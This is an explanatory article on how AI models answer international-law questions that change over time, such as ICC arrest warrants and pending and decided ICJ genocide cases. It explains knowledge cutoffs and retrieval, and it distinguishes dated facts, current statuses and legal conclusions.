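# How AI models should answer legal questions that are still being decided: pending cases, arrest warrants and changing government positions

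## What does it mean to tie an AI's answers to international law, and what can go out of date?

AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about international law, and some of the correct answers depend on the date. One such question is "Is there a warrant for Netanyahu's arrest?" Early in 2024 the answer was no. UN Geneva (2024) reports that on 20 May 2024 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a court in The Hague that tries individuals, applied for a warrant against Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel. For the next six months the best answer was "no, but a prosecutor has asked for one". On 21 November 2024 the International Criminal Court (2024) announced that its judges had issued the warrant, along with one for Yoav Gallant, Israel's former defence minister.

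The warrants have remained in force since then, despite Israel's legal challenges. JURIST's *ICC appeals court orders pretrial chamber to reconsider Israel's jurisdictional challenge* reports that appeals judges sent Israel's challenge to the court's jurisdiction back to a lower chamber for a new decision. Judges later refused to withdraw the warrants, according to The New Arab's *ICC judges reject Israel's request to withdraw Netanyahu arrest warrant*. The court still wanted both men on the second anniversary of the warrants, 21 November 2026, according to *Почти невыездной премьер* (roughly, "A prime minister who can hardly travel") on the Russian-language Israeli news site IsraelInfo.

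A model can get this question wrong without any bias or bad reasoning, simply because its information is out of date. This complicates an otherwise appealing proposal for handling regional conflicts, which is to have models report the relevant international law. If asked whether a particular siege is lawful, such a model would report the relevant rules in the Geneva Conventions and any court ruling on that siege, rather than form its own view. A legal anchor is the ruling, treaty or official legal position that a developer tells a model to use as its reference point on a contested question.

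Similar ideas have been published, mostly about human rights in general rather than particular conflicts. The philosopher Iason Gabriel makes the fullest case for using international norms in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that AI may well be a global technology, so one country's principles of justice will not be enough to guide it. Human rights look like a better candidate because people support them for different reasons. Some think life is sacred, some see a contract between state and citizen, and others think rights promote welfare. If that shared support really is global, a developer can align a model with human rights without imposing one group's values on everybody else. The argument depends heavily on this condition, which Gabriel states explicitly.

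More recent work tests models against international human rights standards. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) presents HumRightsBench, which gives models factual scenarios and checks whether they can connect violations to the right sources of law, mainly UN treaties and the comments of the bodies that interpret them. It uses these sources because their legal force is "independent of any individual or population's expressed preferences". *UDHRBench* (2026) measures models against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and argues that this gives a "more stable normative reference" than culturally specific notions of harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats law as a source of norms for AI in general, and international law is one of many areas it lists, along with tort and property law.

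International law is an appealing basis for a model's answers because anyone can read a treaty or a judgment and check the answer against it. The developer did not write these texts, so users have less reason to accuse it of taking sides. Many states have also accepted the same texts, and *UDHRBench* adds that the EU's AI Act, a UNESCO recommendation and a Council of Europe convention all use human rights law as the standard for judging AI systems.

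Without an anchor, developers can still compare a model's answers with each other. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops Claude, tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political perspectives, and another Claude model grades whether both requests get answers of similar depth and quality. But two equally thorough answers can both be wrong about what a court decided, and developers can find that error only by checking the answers against an outside document.

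The word "stable" needs some care, though. It fits the Universal Declaration, whose text has stood since 1948, and it fits most treaties. It does not fit a court's list of pending cases. The rule against starving civilians has not moved since 2024, while the legal proceedings against the people whom the ICC's prosecutor accuses of breaking it have moved several times. A model anchored to "international law" takes on both the slow part and the fast part, and questions about regional conflicts tend to be about the fast part. (There are other objections to the proposal, above all about which source to follow when sources disagree, and these come later.)

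### Two courts in The Hague

Much of the fast part comes from two courts that share a city and have confusingly similar names.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the principal court of the United Nations. Under Article 34 of its Statute, only states can be parties to its cases, so nobody can sue Netanyahu there, and the court cannot convict anyone. One state can bring a case against another only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction, often through a clause in a treaty such as the Genocide Convention. A judgment binds only those two states in that case, and neither can appeal. The court has no police to enforce its judgments. If the losing state ignores one, Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the other state turn to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

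The ICC is not part of the UN, as JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* notes, and it charges individuals, not states. It was created by the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty that covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. *Netanyahu Skips Signing of 'Board of Peace' Charter*, from the left-wing American news site Common Dreams, reported 125 states parties (states that have joined the treaty) in January 2026. Neither Israel nor the United States is among them.

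The court can charge an Israeli because Article 12 of the Statute gives it jurisdiction over crimes committed on a state party's territory, whoever commits them, as well as over crimes by a state party's nationals. The territorial rule also allowed ICC prosecutors to look into alleged crimes by American troops in Afghanistan. That line of inquiry had been inactive since 2021, and judges formally closed it in November 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations*. In Netanyahu's case the territory is Palestinian. Palestine joined the Rome Statute in 2015, and in 2021 a panel of ICC judges decided by two votes to one to treat it as a state under the Statute, without ruling on whether it is a state in general.

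The JNS opinion article *The court that forgot the law* disputes that step. It argues that joining a treaty is an administrative act and cannot create a state. It also argues that the Palestinian Authority had no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis to pass on to the court, because the Oslo Accords never gave it any. The ICC's prosecutors reply that a state that accepts the Statute is not delegating its own powers. A model that describes the international law on the warrants therefore has to report a position that the court has acted on and that a non-member state rejects.

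The ICC cannot make arrests itself and depends on its member states to carry out its warrants. Before the January 2026 Davos meeting, the Swiss Federal Office of Justice told Haaretz, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that Switzerland would in principle have to arrest a wanted person who entered the country. Hungary had the same duty when Netanyahu visited, but did not arrest him.

Confusing the ICJ with the ICC leads to plausible but false statements. For example, "The UN's court has issued a warrant for Netanyahu" is false because the ICJ does not issue arrest warrants. It is also wrong to say that the ICC is deciding whether Israel committed genocide, since the ICC does not try countries.

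The two courts, and the governments that argue before them and about them, produce several kinds of legal act, and these settle very different amounts:

- A judgment is a court's final decision of a case, and at the ICJ it binds the states that were parties to it.
- An interim order, which the ICJ calls provisional measures, tells states what they must do or avoid while a case is pending, and leaves open who will win.
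- An advisory opinion is the ICJ's answer to a legal question from a UN body; it carries authority but does not bind states as a judgment binds its parties.
- An arrest warrant means that ICC judges have seen "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, the test that Justia's *International Criminal Court Issues Arrest Warrants Against Israeli Prime Minister Netanyahu* (2025) takes from Article 58 of the Rome Statute, and it falls well short of a conviction.
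- A government's legal position is one state's statement of what it thinks the law requires, and a later government can drop it.

### What a model remembers, and until when

A language model learns from text that its developer has collected up to some point. What it has learned doesn't change after training. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing.

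Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for many of its models. According to a late 2025 edition of its *Models overview*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran through July 2025, but the model's knowledge was "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so the training data contains less about the final months before the cutoff. This seems to be a particular problem for legal news, because a ruling from those months may have reached the model only as a few first-day news reports, without later analysis or corrections.

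Cutoffs also fall well before release, because developers need time to train and test. The dates below come from Anthropic's pages *Claude Opus 4.6* and *Claude Opus 5* and OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra*, except Astra's release date, which comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 (reliable); August 2025 (all training data) | 5 February 2026 |
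| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |

Astra's knowledge was thus four months old when OpenAI released it, and a model's knowledge keeps aging for as long as people use it. Anthropic has released newer models than the two Claude models in the table, but it will not retire Opus 4.6 before 5 February 2027 or Opus 5 before 24 July 2027. Somebody who uses Opus 4.6 in its last guaranteed weeks will get answers from a model whose reliable knowledge is about twenty months old.

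A company that has built and tested a product on one version of a model may stay with that version because it does not want the product's behaviour to change overnight. Both developers therefore offer fixed versions, or snapshots, and Anthropic recommended them for products in live use. The longer a product uses the same snapshot, the more out of date the model's knowledge becomes.

On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC itself. On 23 November a federal judge in New York ruled that President Trump had the authority to issue his 2025 sanctions order against ICC judges. Both events came after the training cutoffs of every model in the table, so none of the models can report them without outside information. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that Anthropic's models may have no accurate information about events after their cutoffs.

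The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the model looks up documents while it answers, usually by web search, instead of relying on memory alone. With retrieval, a model from 2025 can in principle report a ruling from yesterday. But retrieval is an add-on and may not be available. OpenAI lists web search among the separate tools that Astra supports, and the November 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* says that an organisation's administrator can disable it. The same model may therefore give the current position in one product and last year's in another, and the user may not know whether the product they are using can search. Even a search can produce an outdated answer, because many old news reports are still online and describe past situations in the present tense.

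### Dated facts, current statuses and legal conclusions

Not everything a model remembers about a legal dispute spoils at the same rate. Consider three statements about Netanyahu.

"On 21 November 2024, ICC judges issued a warrant for Netanyahu's arrest" is a dated fact, meaning a statement that an act took place on a given day. It would remain true even if the judges later withdrew the warrant or an appeals chamber decided that the court never had jurisdiction, because the judges did issue the warrant on that day.

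"The ICC has a warrant out for Netanyahu" is a current status, meaning a statement of how things stand now. IsraelInfo supports it for 21 November 2026. A court decision could make it false on any working day, and a model without retrieval would keep repeating it.

The sentence "Netanyahu committed the war crime of starvation" is a legal conclusion, meaning a statement that conduct was unlawful. No court has reached that conclusion. The judges who issued the warrant found reasonable grounds to believe that he bears criminal responsibility for that crime. A model that reports their finding with its date is stating a dated fact instead of a legal conclusion.

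The case of Mohammed Deif shows how quickly a warrant's status can change, even though it remains true that the court issued it. Deif commanded the military wing of Hamas, and the ICC issued a warrant for him on the same day as the other two. Israel had announced his death that summer, but the court had no confirmation. Hamas acknowledged his death in January 2025, and in February, The New Arab reports, the court said that its judges had withdrawn the warrant. If a model whose training data ended in December 2024 had been asked in March 2025 whether the ICC had issued a warrant for Deif, it would have correctly said yes. It would probably also have said yes if asked whether the ICC was seeking his arrest, which would have been wrong. Nothing in its training data would have shown that only the second answer was out of date.

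Tying an AI's answers to international law means relying on courts and governments, which mostly supply facts about what happened on a particular day. A model can still accurately report a judgment, an order or a ministerial statement years later. But people who ask about a conflict usually want to know how matters stand today or who is in the right. To describe the current situation, a model needs evidence that nothing has changed since the events it is reporting. It can base an answer about who is in the right on international law only if a court has decided the point, and in many of the disputes people ask about, no court has done so yet.

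## What has the International Court of Justice decided while a case is still pending?

The ICJ has issued three binding orders against Israel over the war in Gaza, but it has not decided whether Israel committed genocide there. South Africa made that accusation in December 2023, and The Times of Israel's *ICJ ruling on Myanmar presents new difficulties for Israel’s fight* puts a decision no earlier than 2030. Until then, a model that relies on the ICJ will be answering questions about an undecided case, and what it can truthfully say will depend on the stage the case has reached.

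### From application to judgment

A case starts with an application, in which one state accuses another and explains why the court has jurisdiction. No judge vets the accusation first, so a pending case shows only that a government chose to bring it. South Africa relied on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which lets any party to the convention take another party to the ICJ in a dispute about genocide. It did not have to show that the war had harmed South Africa, because the court holds that every party has an interest in the others' compliance.

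The applicant can ask for provisional measures straight away, and the court deals with such requests quickly. It heard South Africa and Israel on 11 and 12 January 2024 and issued its first order on 26 January, four weeks after South Africa filed the case.

The applicant then files a memorial, its full written argument. The other state has three months to object that the court lacks jurisdiction or that the claims are inadmissible (unfit for the court to hear even if it has jurisdiction). If raised in time, these preliminary objections halt work on the merits until the court rules on them. A state can instead wait and put its objections in its counter-memorial, the full written answer to the memorial. Israel did this, so both sides will argue jurisdiction and the merits in the same documents.

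The court may allow a second round, with a reply from the applicant and a rejoinder from the respondent. Under the court's rules, quoted in Nowosenetz (2026), states should use this round to address "the issues that still divide them", not to repeat themselves. Outsiders normally cannot read any of these documents before the hearings begin, and Daily Maverick (2026), a South African news site, notes that even then either party can object to publication. Anyone who describes the arguments in Israel's counter-memorial today, including an AI model, is relying on what Israel has chosen to tell the public.

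Hearings come next, followed by deliberation and then the judgment. For each stage, the table gives a true sentence and a false one that people easily mistake for it.

| Stage | What the court has settled | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Nothing | "South Africa accused Israel of genocide at the ICJ on 29 December 2023." | "The ICJ has charged Israel with genocide." |
| Provisional measures | What a state must do for now | "On 26 January 2024 the ICJ ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts in Gaza." | "On 26 January 2024 the ICJ ruled that Israel was committing genocide." |
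| Preliminary objections | Once it rules, which claims it can hear | "In September 2026 the ICJ heard Germany's objections to Nicaragua's case." | "In September 2026 the ICJ heard evidence on whether Germany aided genocide." |
| Written pleadings | Only the timetable | "Israel has until 22 May 2029 to file its rejoinder." | "The ICJ will rule on Gaza in May 2029." |
| Hearings | Nothing until the judges decide | "In January 2024 Israel's lawyers told the ICJ that Israel had no genocidal intent." | "The ICJ tried Israel for genocide in January 2024." |
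| Judgment | The dispute between the two states | "On 19 November 2026 the ICJ held Myanmar responsible for genocide." | "On 19 November 2026 the ICJ convicted Myanmar's generals of genocide." |

In the January 2024 hearings, the judges were only considering whether to issue an interim order. The table includes the hearings because people mistake them for a trial, since lawyers on both sides argued about genocide on live television.

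### The tests for an interim order

The court's order of 26 January 2024, the ICJ's *Request for the Indication of Provisional Measures* (2024), works through the tests in turn. Before it orders provisional measures, the court must find that:

1. it has prima facie jurisdiction, meaning that the treaty provisions in question appear to give it jurisdiction, although it may later decide that they do not;
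2. the rights that the applicant wants to protect are at least plausible;
3. a link exists between those rights and the measures that the applicant wants;
4. there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to those rights (harm that a later judgment could not undo) before the court gives its final decision.

None of the tests on this list requires the judges to decide whether the respondent has broken the law. They wrote that they could make that finding only at the merits stage, and that their order "in no way prejudges" the merits or even jurisdiction.

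Israel contested jurisdiction, arguing that the two countries had no legal dispute when South Africa filed its case. It had offered South Africa a meeting two days earlier, and South Africa had not taken up the offer. The judges instead found that the two governments' earlier public statements were enough to establish a dispute for the time being. South Africa had told the UN General Assembly on 12 December 2023 that Israel was violating the Genocide Convention, and Israel's Foreign Ministry had called the accusation "morally repugnant".

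Israel argued against urgency by pointing to its efforts to help civilians, including water pipelines, field hospitals and reopened bakeries. The court welcomed such steps but thought they were not enough to remove the risk, given the hunger and displacement that UN agencies were reporting.

South Africa had asked for nine measures, and the first was an immediate suspension of Israel's military operations in Gaza. The court did not grant that one. It ordered Israel to do six things:

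- take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against Palestinians in Gaza;
- ensure that its own military commits none;
- prevent and punish direct and public incitement to genocide;
- enable the provision of basic services and humanitarian aid;
- preserve evidence;
- report back within a month.

The court can order a state to obey the Genocide Convention without first deciding that the state has violated it, and it did so here. An order not to commit genocide is easy to misread as a finding that the state has been committing it.

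The votes were 15 to 2 on four of the measures and 16 to 1 on the other two. Only Judge Julia Sebutinde of Uganda opposed all six. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court whom Israel had chosen to sit in the case, voted for the measures on incitement and humanitarian aid, so it is wrong to say that Israel's judge rejected the order.

### What did the court find "plausible"?

The plausibility test has caused more confusion than any other part of the order. The court concluded that "at least some of the rights claimed by South Africa" were plausible. It named the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from genocide and South Africa's right to seek Israel's compliance with the convention. Journalists, politicians and campaigners soon shortened this to "the ICJ found it plausible that Israel is committing genocide".

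Joan Donoghue, the court's president when it issued the order, rejected that summary. In April 2024, after leaving the court, she told the BBC programme *HARDtalk* that the judges had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide and that South Africa could bring its claim. She said they had not decided that the claim of genocide was plausible. The order's wording supports her, because the judges wrote that at this stage they "need only decide whether the rights claimed by South Africa" were plausible.

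Other lawyers read more into the finding. Earlier that month, more than 600 British lawyers, including three former Supreme Court justices, had written to the prime minister that the court had found a plausible risk of genocide. This is the main alternative to Donoghue's reading, and parts of the order support it too.

The judges' test for whether the rights were plausible seems to have depended on facts as well as law. Every national group has a right under the convention not to suffer genocide, and nobody in the courtroom denied that Palestinians have that right. If the judges had only needed to confirm that it exists, they could have stopped after finding that Palestinians appear to be a protected group. Instead, they recorded the numbers of dead and displaced, the UN's warnings about hunger, and statements by three Israeli leaders, including Gallant's announcement of a "complete siege",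 before concluding that these "facts and circumstances" were sufficient to make the rights plausible.

Israel had asked the court to look at the facts. It argued that finding the claimed rights plausible was not enough, and that neither its conduct nor its officials' statements supported a "plausible inference" of genocidal intent. The judges examined facts but never wrote whether they found such an inference plausible.

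Two judges who voted for every measure weighed the evidence in their own declarations. Georg Nolte of Germany did not find it plausible that Israel was conducting its military operation with genocidal intent, and he based his vote on the officials' statements. Dalveer Bhandari of India thought that the scale of the destruction could by itself support a finding that the rights were plausible. Nolte's declaration seriously weakens the popular summary, because he supported the whole order while rejecting the idea that the summary attributes to the court.

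Donoghue is probably right about what the court decided, while her critics have a point about how it reached that decision. Even on the broadest reading, plausibility is a low threshold, far below proof. A model can avoid taking sides by using "plausible" only to describe the rights. It can say the court found that the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from genocide was plausible, and that there was a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to that right. Donoghue's correction can also be overused. Someone who says that the court "only found that Palestinians have rights" leaves out the risk. Daily Maverick makes a smaller mistake when it reports that the court found it plausible that some of these rights were at risk. The judges applied "plausible" to the rights and found the risk to be real and imminent.

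### The later orders and the question of compliance

South Africa made further requests to the court in 2024, and two of them led to new orders. On 28 March the judges ordered Israel to ensure the unhindered provision of aid "without delay" and in full cooperation with the UN, as quoted in the South African Presidency's *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026* (2026). The ICJ issued its third order, *Request for the Modification of the Order of 28 March 2024* (2024), on 24 May, during Israel's offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza. It required Israel to keep the Rafah crossing open for aid and to let UN investigators into Gaza.

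In the third order, the court also told Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, but the judges disagreed about what that sentence meant. It also mentions conditions of life that could bring about the physical destruction of the Palestinian group. Judge Dire Tladi of South Africa read the sentence as an order to stop the offensive, while Barak thought it covered only operations that might create such conditions. Both readings concern Rafah, so "the ICJ ordered a ceasefire in Gaza" is not true of any of the three orders. Barak and Sebutinde voted against the order, according to Diakonia's *The ICJ's Third Order on Provisional Measures*, and the court again called for the immediate release of the hostages in Gaza.

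The orders did not lapse when a ceasefire began in October 2025, because they protect rights until the final decision. South Africa maintains that they still bind Israel. On 25 August 2026 it sent a dossier to the committee of judges that monitors compliance, and it accuses Israel of ignoring the orders, according to DIRCO's *South Africa submits dossier to the ICJ on Israel’s non-compliance* (2026), a statement from South Africa's foreign ministry. This is one party's account, and the court may take years to rule on it. In the Myanmar case, the court did not find that Myanmar had breached an interim order from 2020 until the final judgment, according to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026).

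The facts in an interim order also go out of date. The January 2024 order puts the number of Palestinians killed at 25,700, a figure the judges took from a UN report of that week. South Africa's statement of August 2026 gives at least 73,407. A model that uses the court's order to answer a question about the current death toll will give an outdated figure, even though the source is excellent.

UN bodies and experts have published close to a dozen reports on Israeli crimes in Gaza since the ICJ's May 2024 order, according to Al-Haq (2026), a Palestinian human rights organisation. Some explicitly accuse Israel of genocide. None is an ICJ decision, even when news outlets report that "the UN" has found genocide.

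### Israel's defence and the states that want to intervene

South Africa filed its memorial on 28 October 2024. The court had given Israel until 28 July 2025 to answer. The ICJ's *South Africa v. Israel* (2025), an order of 14 April 2025, extended the deadline to January 2026, and a further extension moved it to 12 March 2026. Israel had cited problems with evidence and procedure and the growing number of states that wanted to intervene. South Africa objected that the humanitarian emergency in Gaza did not allow for delay.

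Israel filed its counter-memorial on 12 March 2026. The Jerusalem Post puts its length at about 1,000 pages. Israel's Foreign Ministry has said that in the document Israel challenges the court's jurisdiction and asks the court to dismiss all of South Africa's allegations. In January 2024 the court found only that it had jurisdiction prima facie, so it has not yet made a final decision on jurisdiction.

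The United States, Hungary, Fiji and Namibia filed declarations of intervention on the same day, bringing the total to 22 countries. States that belong to a treaty can ask to give the court their view of how to interpret it. The court can refuse, and states that intervene do not become parties to the case. The American declaration deals mainly with the definition of genocide and the "standard of intent", and Daily Maverick reads it as clearly on Israel's side. Ireland has argued for a wider definition, under which a state could have genocidal intent if a reasonable person would have foreseen genocide as the likely result of its actions.

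The court may not admit the American declaration. The United States joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation to Article IX, which covers the ICJ's jurisdiction. In Ukraine's case against Russia, the court admitted 32 of the 33 states that wanted to intervene on Russia's objections, and rejected the United States because of that reservation. This time the United States has concentrated on a different article. When it filed, the court had not yet decided which interventions to admit. The statement that the United States filed a declaration on 12 March 2026 will stay true whatever the judges decide, but whether it has joined the case depends on their decision.

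### Why will the case run until at least 2029?

On 21 May 2026 the court gave South Africa until 22 November 2027 to file its reply and Israel until 22 May 2029 to file its rejoinder. The Jerusalem Post expects no further hearings before late 2029, or possibly 2030.

Israel argues that the timetable shows the case is weak. Its Foreign Ministry said on 31 May that the case was "collapsing" and that South Africa had gone from claiming urgency to asking "to buy more time", according to JNS's *Israel* (2026). Gilad Noam, a member of Israel's legal team, argued that the request for more time showed that the allegations were unfounded.

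South Africa blames Israel's late objections and the size of its defence. The South African Presidency points out that Israel could have objected to jurisdiction by January 2025 but waited until March 2026, so South Africa must now answer those objections in its reply. It adds that the parties have filed a reply and a rejoinder in every previous case under the Genocide Convention.

The record supports parts of both accounts. South Africa asked for at least 18 months, a long time for a state that had called the matter an emergency. But Israel had earlier received more than seven extra months over South Africa's objection. JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa’s genocide case* reports that Israel opposed a second round but wanted the same 18 months for itself if South Africa got them. The article says South Africa agreed to "an effective 36-month extension",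 but half of that time is Israel's, and "extension" is imprecise because South Africa had no earlier deadline for a reply.

None of this is evidence about who will win. Cases of this kind are slow. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued over genocide in 1993 and got its judgment in 2007. The Myanmar judgment of November 2026 did not decide anything about Gaza, although Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, thinks it strengthens South Africa's legal argument and may also make the judges more cautious.

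The court made the order on 21 May and published it on 29 May. Nowosenetz gives 29 May as the date of the ruling, so a model that searches the web may find both dates. The deadlines may also change again, since the court has already moved Israel's deadline twice.

### Nicaragua v. Germany

Nicaragua sued Germany on 1 March 2024, accusing it of facilitating genocide in Gaza through its political, financial and military support for Israel. In April 2024 the court refused to order provisional measures, so Germany did not have to stop its arms exports, but the case continued. A decision to grant or refuse provisional measures does not settle whether the respondent broke the law.

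Nicaragua has since accused Germany of ignoring "the Court's Order of April 30, 2024", in a government statement published by Orinoco Tribune (*Statement by the Government of Nicaragua on ICJ Hearings vs Germany*). In that order, the judges turned down Nicaragua's request, although they also reminded states of their obligations when they supply arms to parties in a conflict. Someone who read only the statement could easily conclude that the court had ordered Germany to stop sending weapons.

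Germany filed preliminary objections on 21 October 2025, and work on the merits stopped. At the hearings of 7 to 10 September 2026, its lawyers argued that no legal dispute had existed when Nicaragua sued and that some of the claims fell outside the court's jurisdiction. According to Yeni Şafak's *Germany challenges ICJ jurisdiction in Nicaragua genocide case*, they also argued that the judges could not rule on Germany's help to Israel without first ruling on the conduct of Israel itself, which is not a party and has not consented. Nicaragua replied that Germany has its own obligations, which the court can judge separately.

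The judges had not announced a decision on these objections by late November 2026, when N1's *Presuda ICY-a o obvezi sprječavanja genocida drastično mijenja međunarodno pravo* (roughly, "ICJ judgment on the duty to prevent genocide drastically changes international law") described Germany as still defending the case. If Germany wins on jurisdiction, the case will end without a ruling on whether Germany helped Israel commit genocide. It would then be wrong to say that the ICJ had cleared Germany, just as it is wrong now to say that the court is investigating Germany's guilt.

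### Ukraine v. Russia

Ukraine sued Russia at the ICJ under the Genocide Convention two days after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Russia had justified the invasion partly by claiming that Ukraine was committing genocide in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked the court to declare that claim false and to rule that Russia had no right to use force because of it. Many people wrongly assume that Ukraine sued to accuse Russia of genocide.

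On 16 March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. But on 2 February 2024, ruling on Russia's preliminary objections, it found that it had no jurisdiction over the claim that Russia's use of force had violated the Genocide Convention. It kept only Ukraine's request for a declaration that there is no credible evidence that Ukraine committed genocide in the Donbas. In December 2025 it admitted counter-claims in which Russia accuses Ukraine of breaching the convention. The pending case is therefore about Ukraine's conduct, and a model that says the ICJ is deciding whether Russia committed genocide in Ukraine is wrong.

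The case also shows how provisional a finding of prima facie jurisdiction is. In the Gaza order of January 2024, the judges cited their 2022 order against Russia as authority for all four tests. One week later, they decided that they had no jurisdiction over the largest part of the case against Russia. South Africa's position is different because it accuses Israel of committing genocide, which the convention clearly covers. But Israel's objections to jurisdiction are still pending, and no one can tell from the January 2024 order how the court will rule on them.

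## What changes when a final judgment arrives?

The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in November 2019 over the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. The court issued an interim order in January 2020, rejected Myanmar's preliminary objections in July 2022 and heard the merits in January 2026. On 19 November 2026 it ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide. A model that answered "the court has not decided" was correct until that ruling, but would be wrong to give the same answer afterwards.

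### The findings

Article II of the Genocide Convention lists five kinds of act, from killing to the forcible transfer of children. They amount to genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar's forces had committed three of them against the Rohingya with that intent: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births (Human Rights Watch, *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide*, 2026). The Gambia also accused Myanmar of inflicting living conditions meant to destroy the group, but the judges did not find the evidence for this conclusive.

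The online guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, which works only from the judgment and the main dissent, gives the votes on the other points. The judges ruled that Myanmar:

- failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks alongside its forces (nine votes to six);
- has failed to punish the people responsible (eleven to four);
- has not passed the laws that the convention requires (fourteen to one);
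- did not directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide (fourteen to one).

The judges also found that Myanmar had breached the 2020 interim order's requirement to preserve evidence, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a summary by the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar.

Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the judges rejected the claim that Myanmar had incited private persons to commit genocide, but still found that the army had run a coordinated Facebook network portraying the Rohingya as a threat. They treated this hate speech as evidence of the army's own intent.

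The court ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects, change its laws, let displaced Rohingya return safely and pay compensation, but it did not set an amount. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done and what it proposes to pay, and the court will settle the rest in a later phase. The case is therefore not over, although the court has decided whether Myanmar committed genocide.

News reports differ on which years the finding covers. Human Rights Watch and The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026) give 2016–2017. But the court's own statement, quoted in Hanson's *World Court Finds Myanmar Violated Genocide Convention* (2026), refers to "the 2017 'clearance operations'", the army's term for its campaign. Guinee360's *Génocide contre les Rohingya* (2026) also gives 2017 when describing the operative clause, the part of a judgment that states the court's decision.

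The confusion probably comes from The Gambia's allegations. Before the ruling, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* noted that they covered both years. The table of contents in the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) lists "previous military operations targeting the Rohingya" among the evidence of intent. The judges seem to have used earlier operations to infer the army's intent in 2017, so 2017 is the year to give.

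Models need to take similar care with the death toll. The Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026) reports that the court said Myanmar's forces killed about 10,000 Rohingya. According to Aceris Law, the judges thought the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 but did not set a total.

### How do judges prove intent?

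Killing thousands of civilians is not genocide unless the killers intend to destroy the group the victims belong to. Governments seldom put such an aim in writing, so judges usually have to infer it from what the governments' forces did. The ICJ applies two strict rules when it infers intent, and Martin (2026) complains in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that public debate treats them as one.

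The standard of proof is how sure the judges must be. For genocide, the evidence must be "fully conclusive". The international lawyer Marko Milanovic thinks that in practice this is the same as "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard in criminal trials (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the rule of inference, the judges may infer an intent to destroy the group from a pattern of conduct only if that is the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The court kept both rules in the Myanmar judgment.

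Myanmar offered three other explanations for its army's conduct: it was fighting insurgents, driving the Rohingya out, or punishing them collectively. An armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, had attacked at least 30 security posts on 25 August 2017, the day the army's operations began, and the court accepted that these attacks took place. But The Rio Times quotes the court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, as saying that executions of men and boys, widespread sexual violence, attacks on babies and the methodical burning of villages were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations". The judges also thought the scale and methods of the violence went beyond what an intent to punish could explain, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026).

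The majority considered the 2017 campaign alongside wider evidence. Akin's list of this evidence includes decades of discrimination, hate speech, the forced displacement of the Rohingya, and the settlement of other people on their land. Some of this is not genocide in itself, but it can help to show why the army was killing people.

The court also ruled that an army can pursue a military aim and intend to destroy a group at the same time. Under the "only reasonable inference" rule, the accusation succeeds if every reasonable explanation of the evidence includes an intent to destroy the group, and fails otherwise. The rule does not require that intent to be the army's only aim, so the accusation can succeed even if the army also wanted to defeat insurgents. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, writes that the judges agreed on this distinction but disagreed about which inferences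 the evidence allowed.

The court also gave different weight to different UN investigations. It treated the reports of a UN fact-finding mission with some caution because the mission had required only "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings, the same wording as the test for an ICC arrest warrant. It gave considerable weight to the IIMM's reports, which met a standard close to that of a criminal trial. A model that cites "the UN" on genocide should therefore name the body and give the standard of proof it used.

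### Why did six judges disagree?

In a joint opinion, the six dissenters wrote that they had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the violence, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. If either is reasonable, genocide is not the only reasonable inference. They also accused the majority of weakening the standard of proof by piling up background evidence.

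Displacement is the harder explanation to rule out. An army that wants people gone may kill some of them and burn their homes to frighten the rest into leaving, and more than 700,000 Rohingya did flee to Bangladesh. Cohen and Shany (2026) make a related criticism in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, arguing that the court's approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

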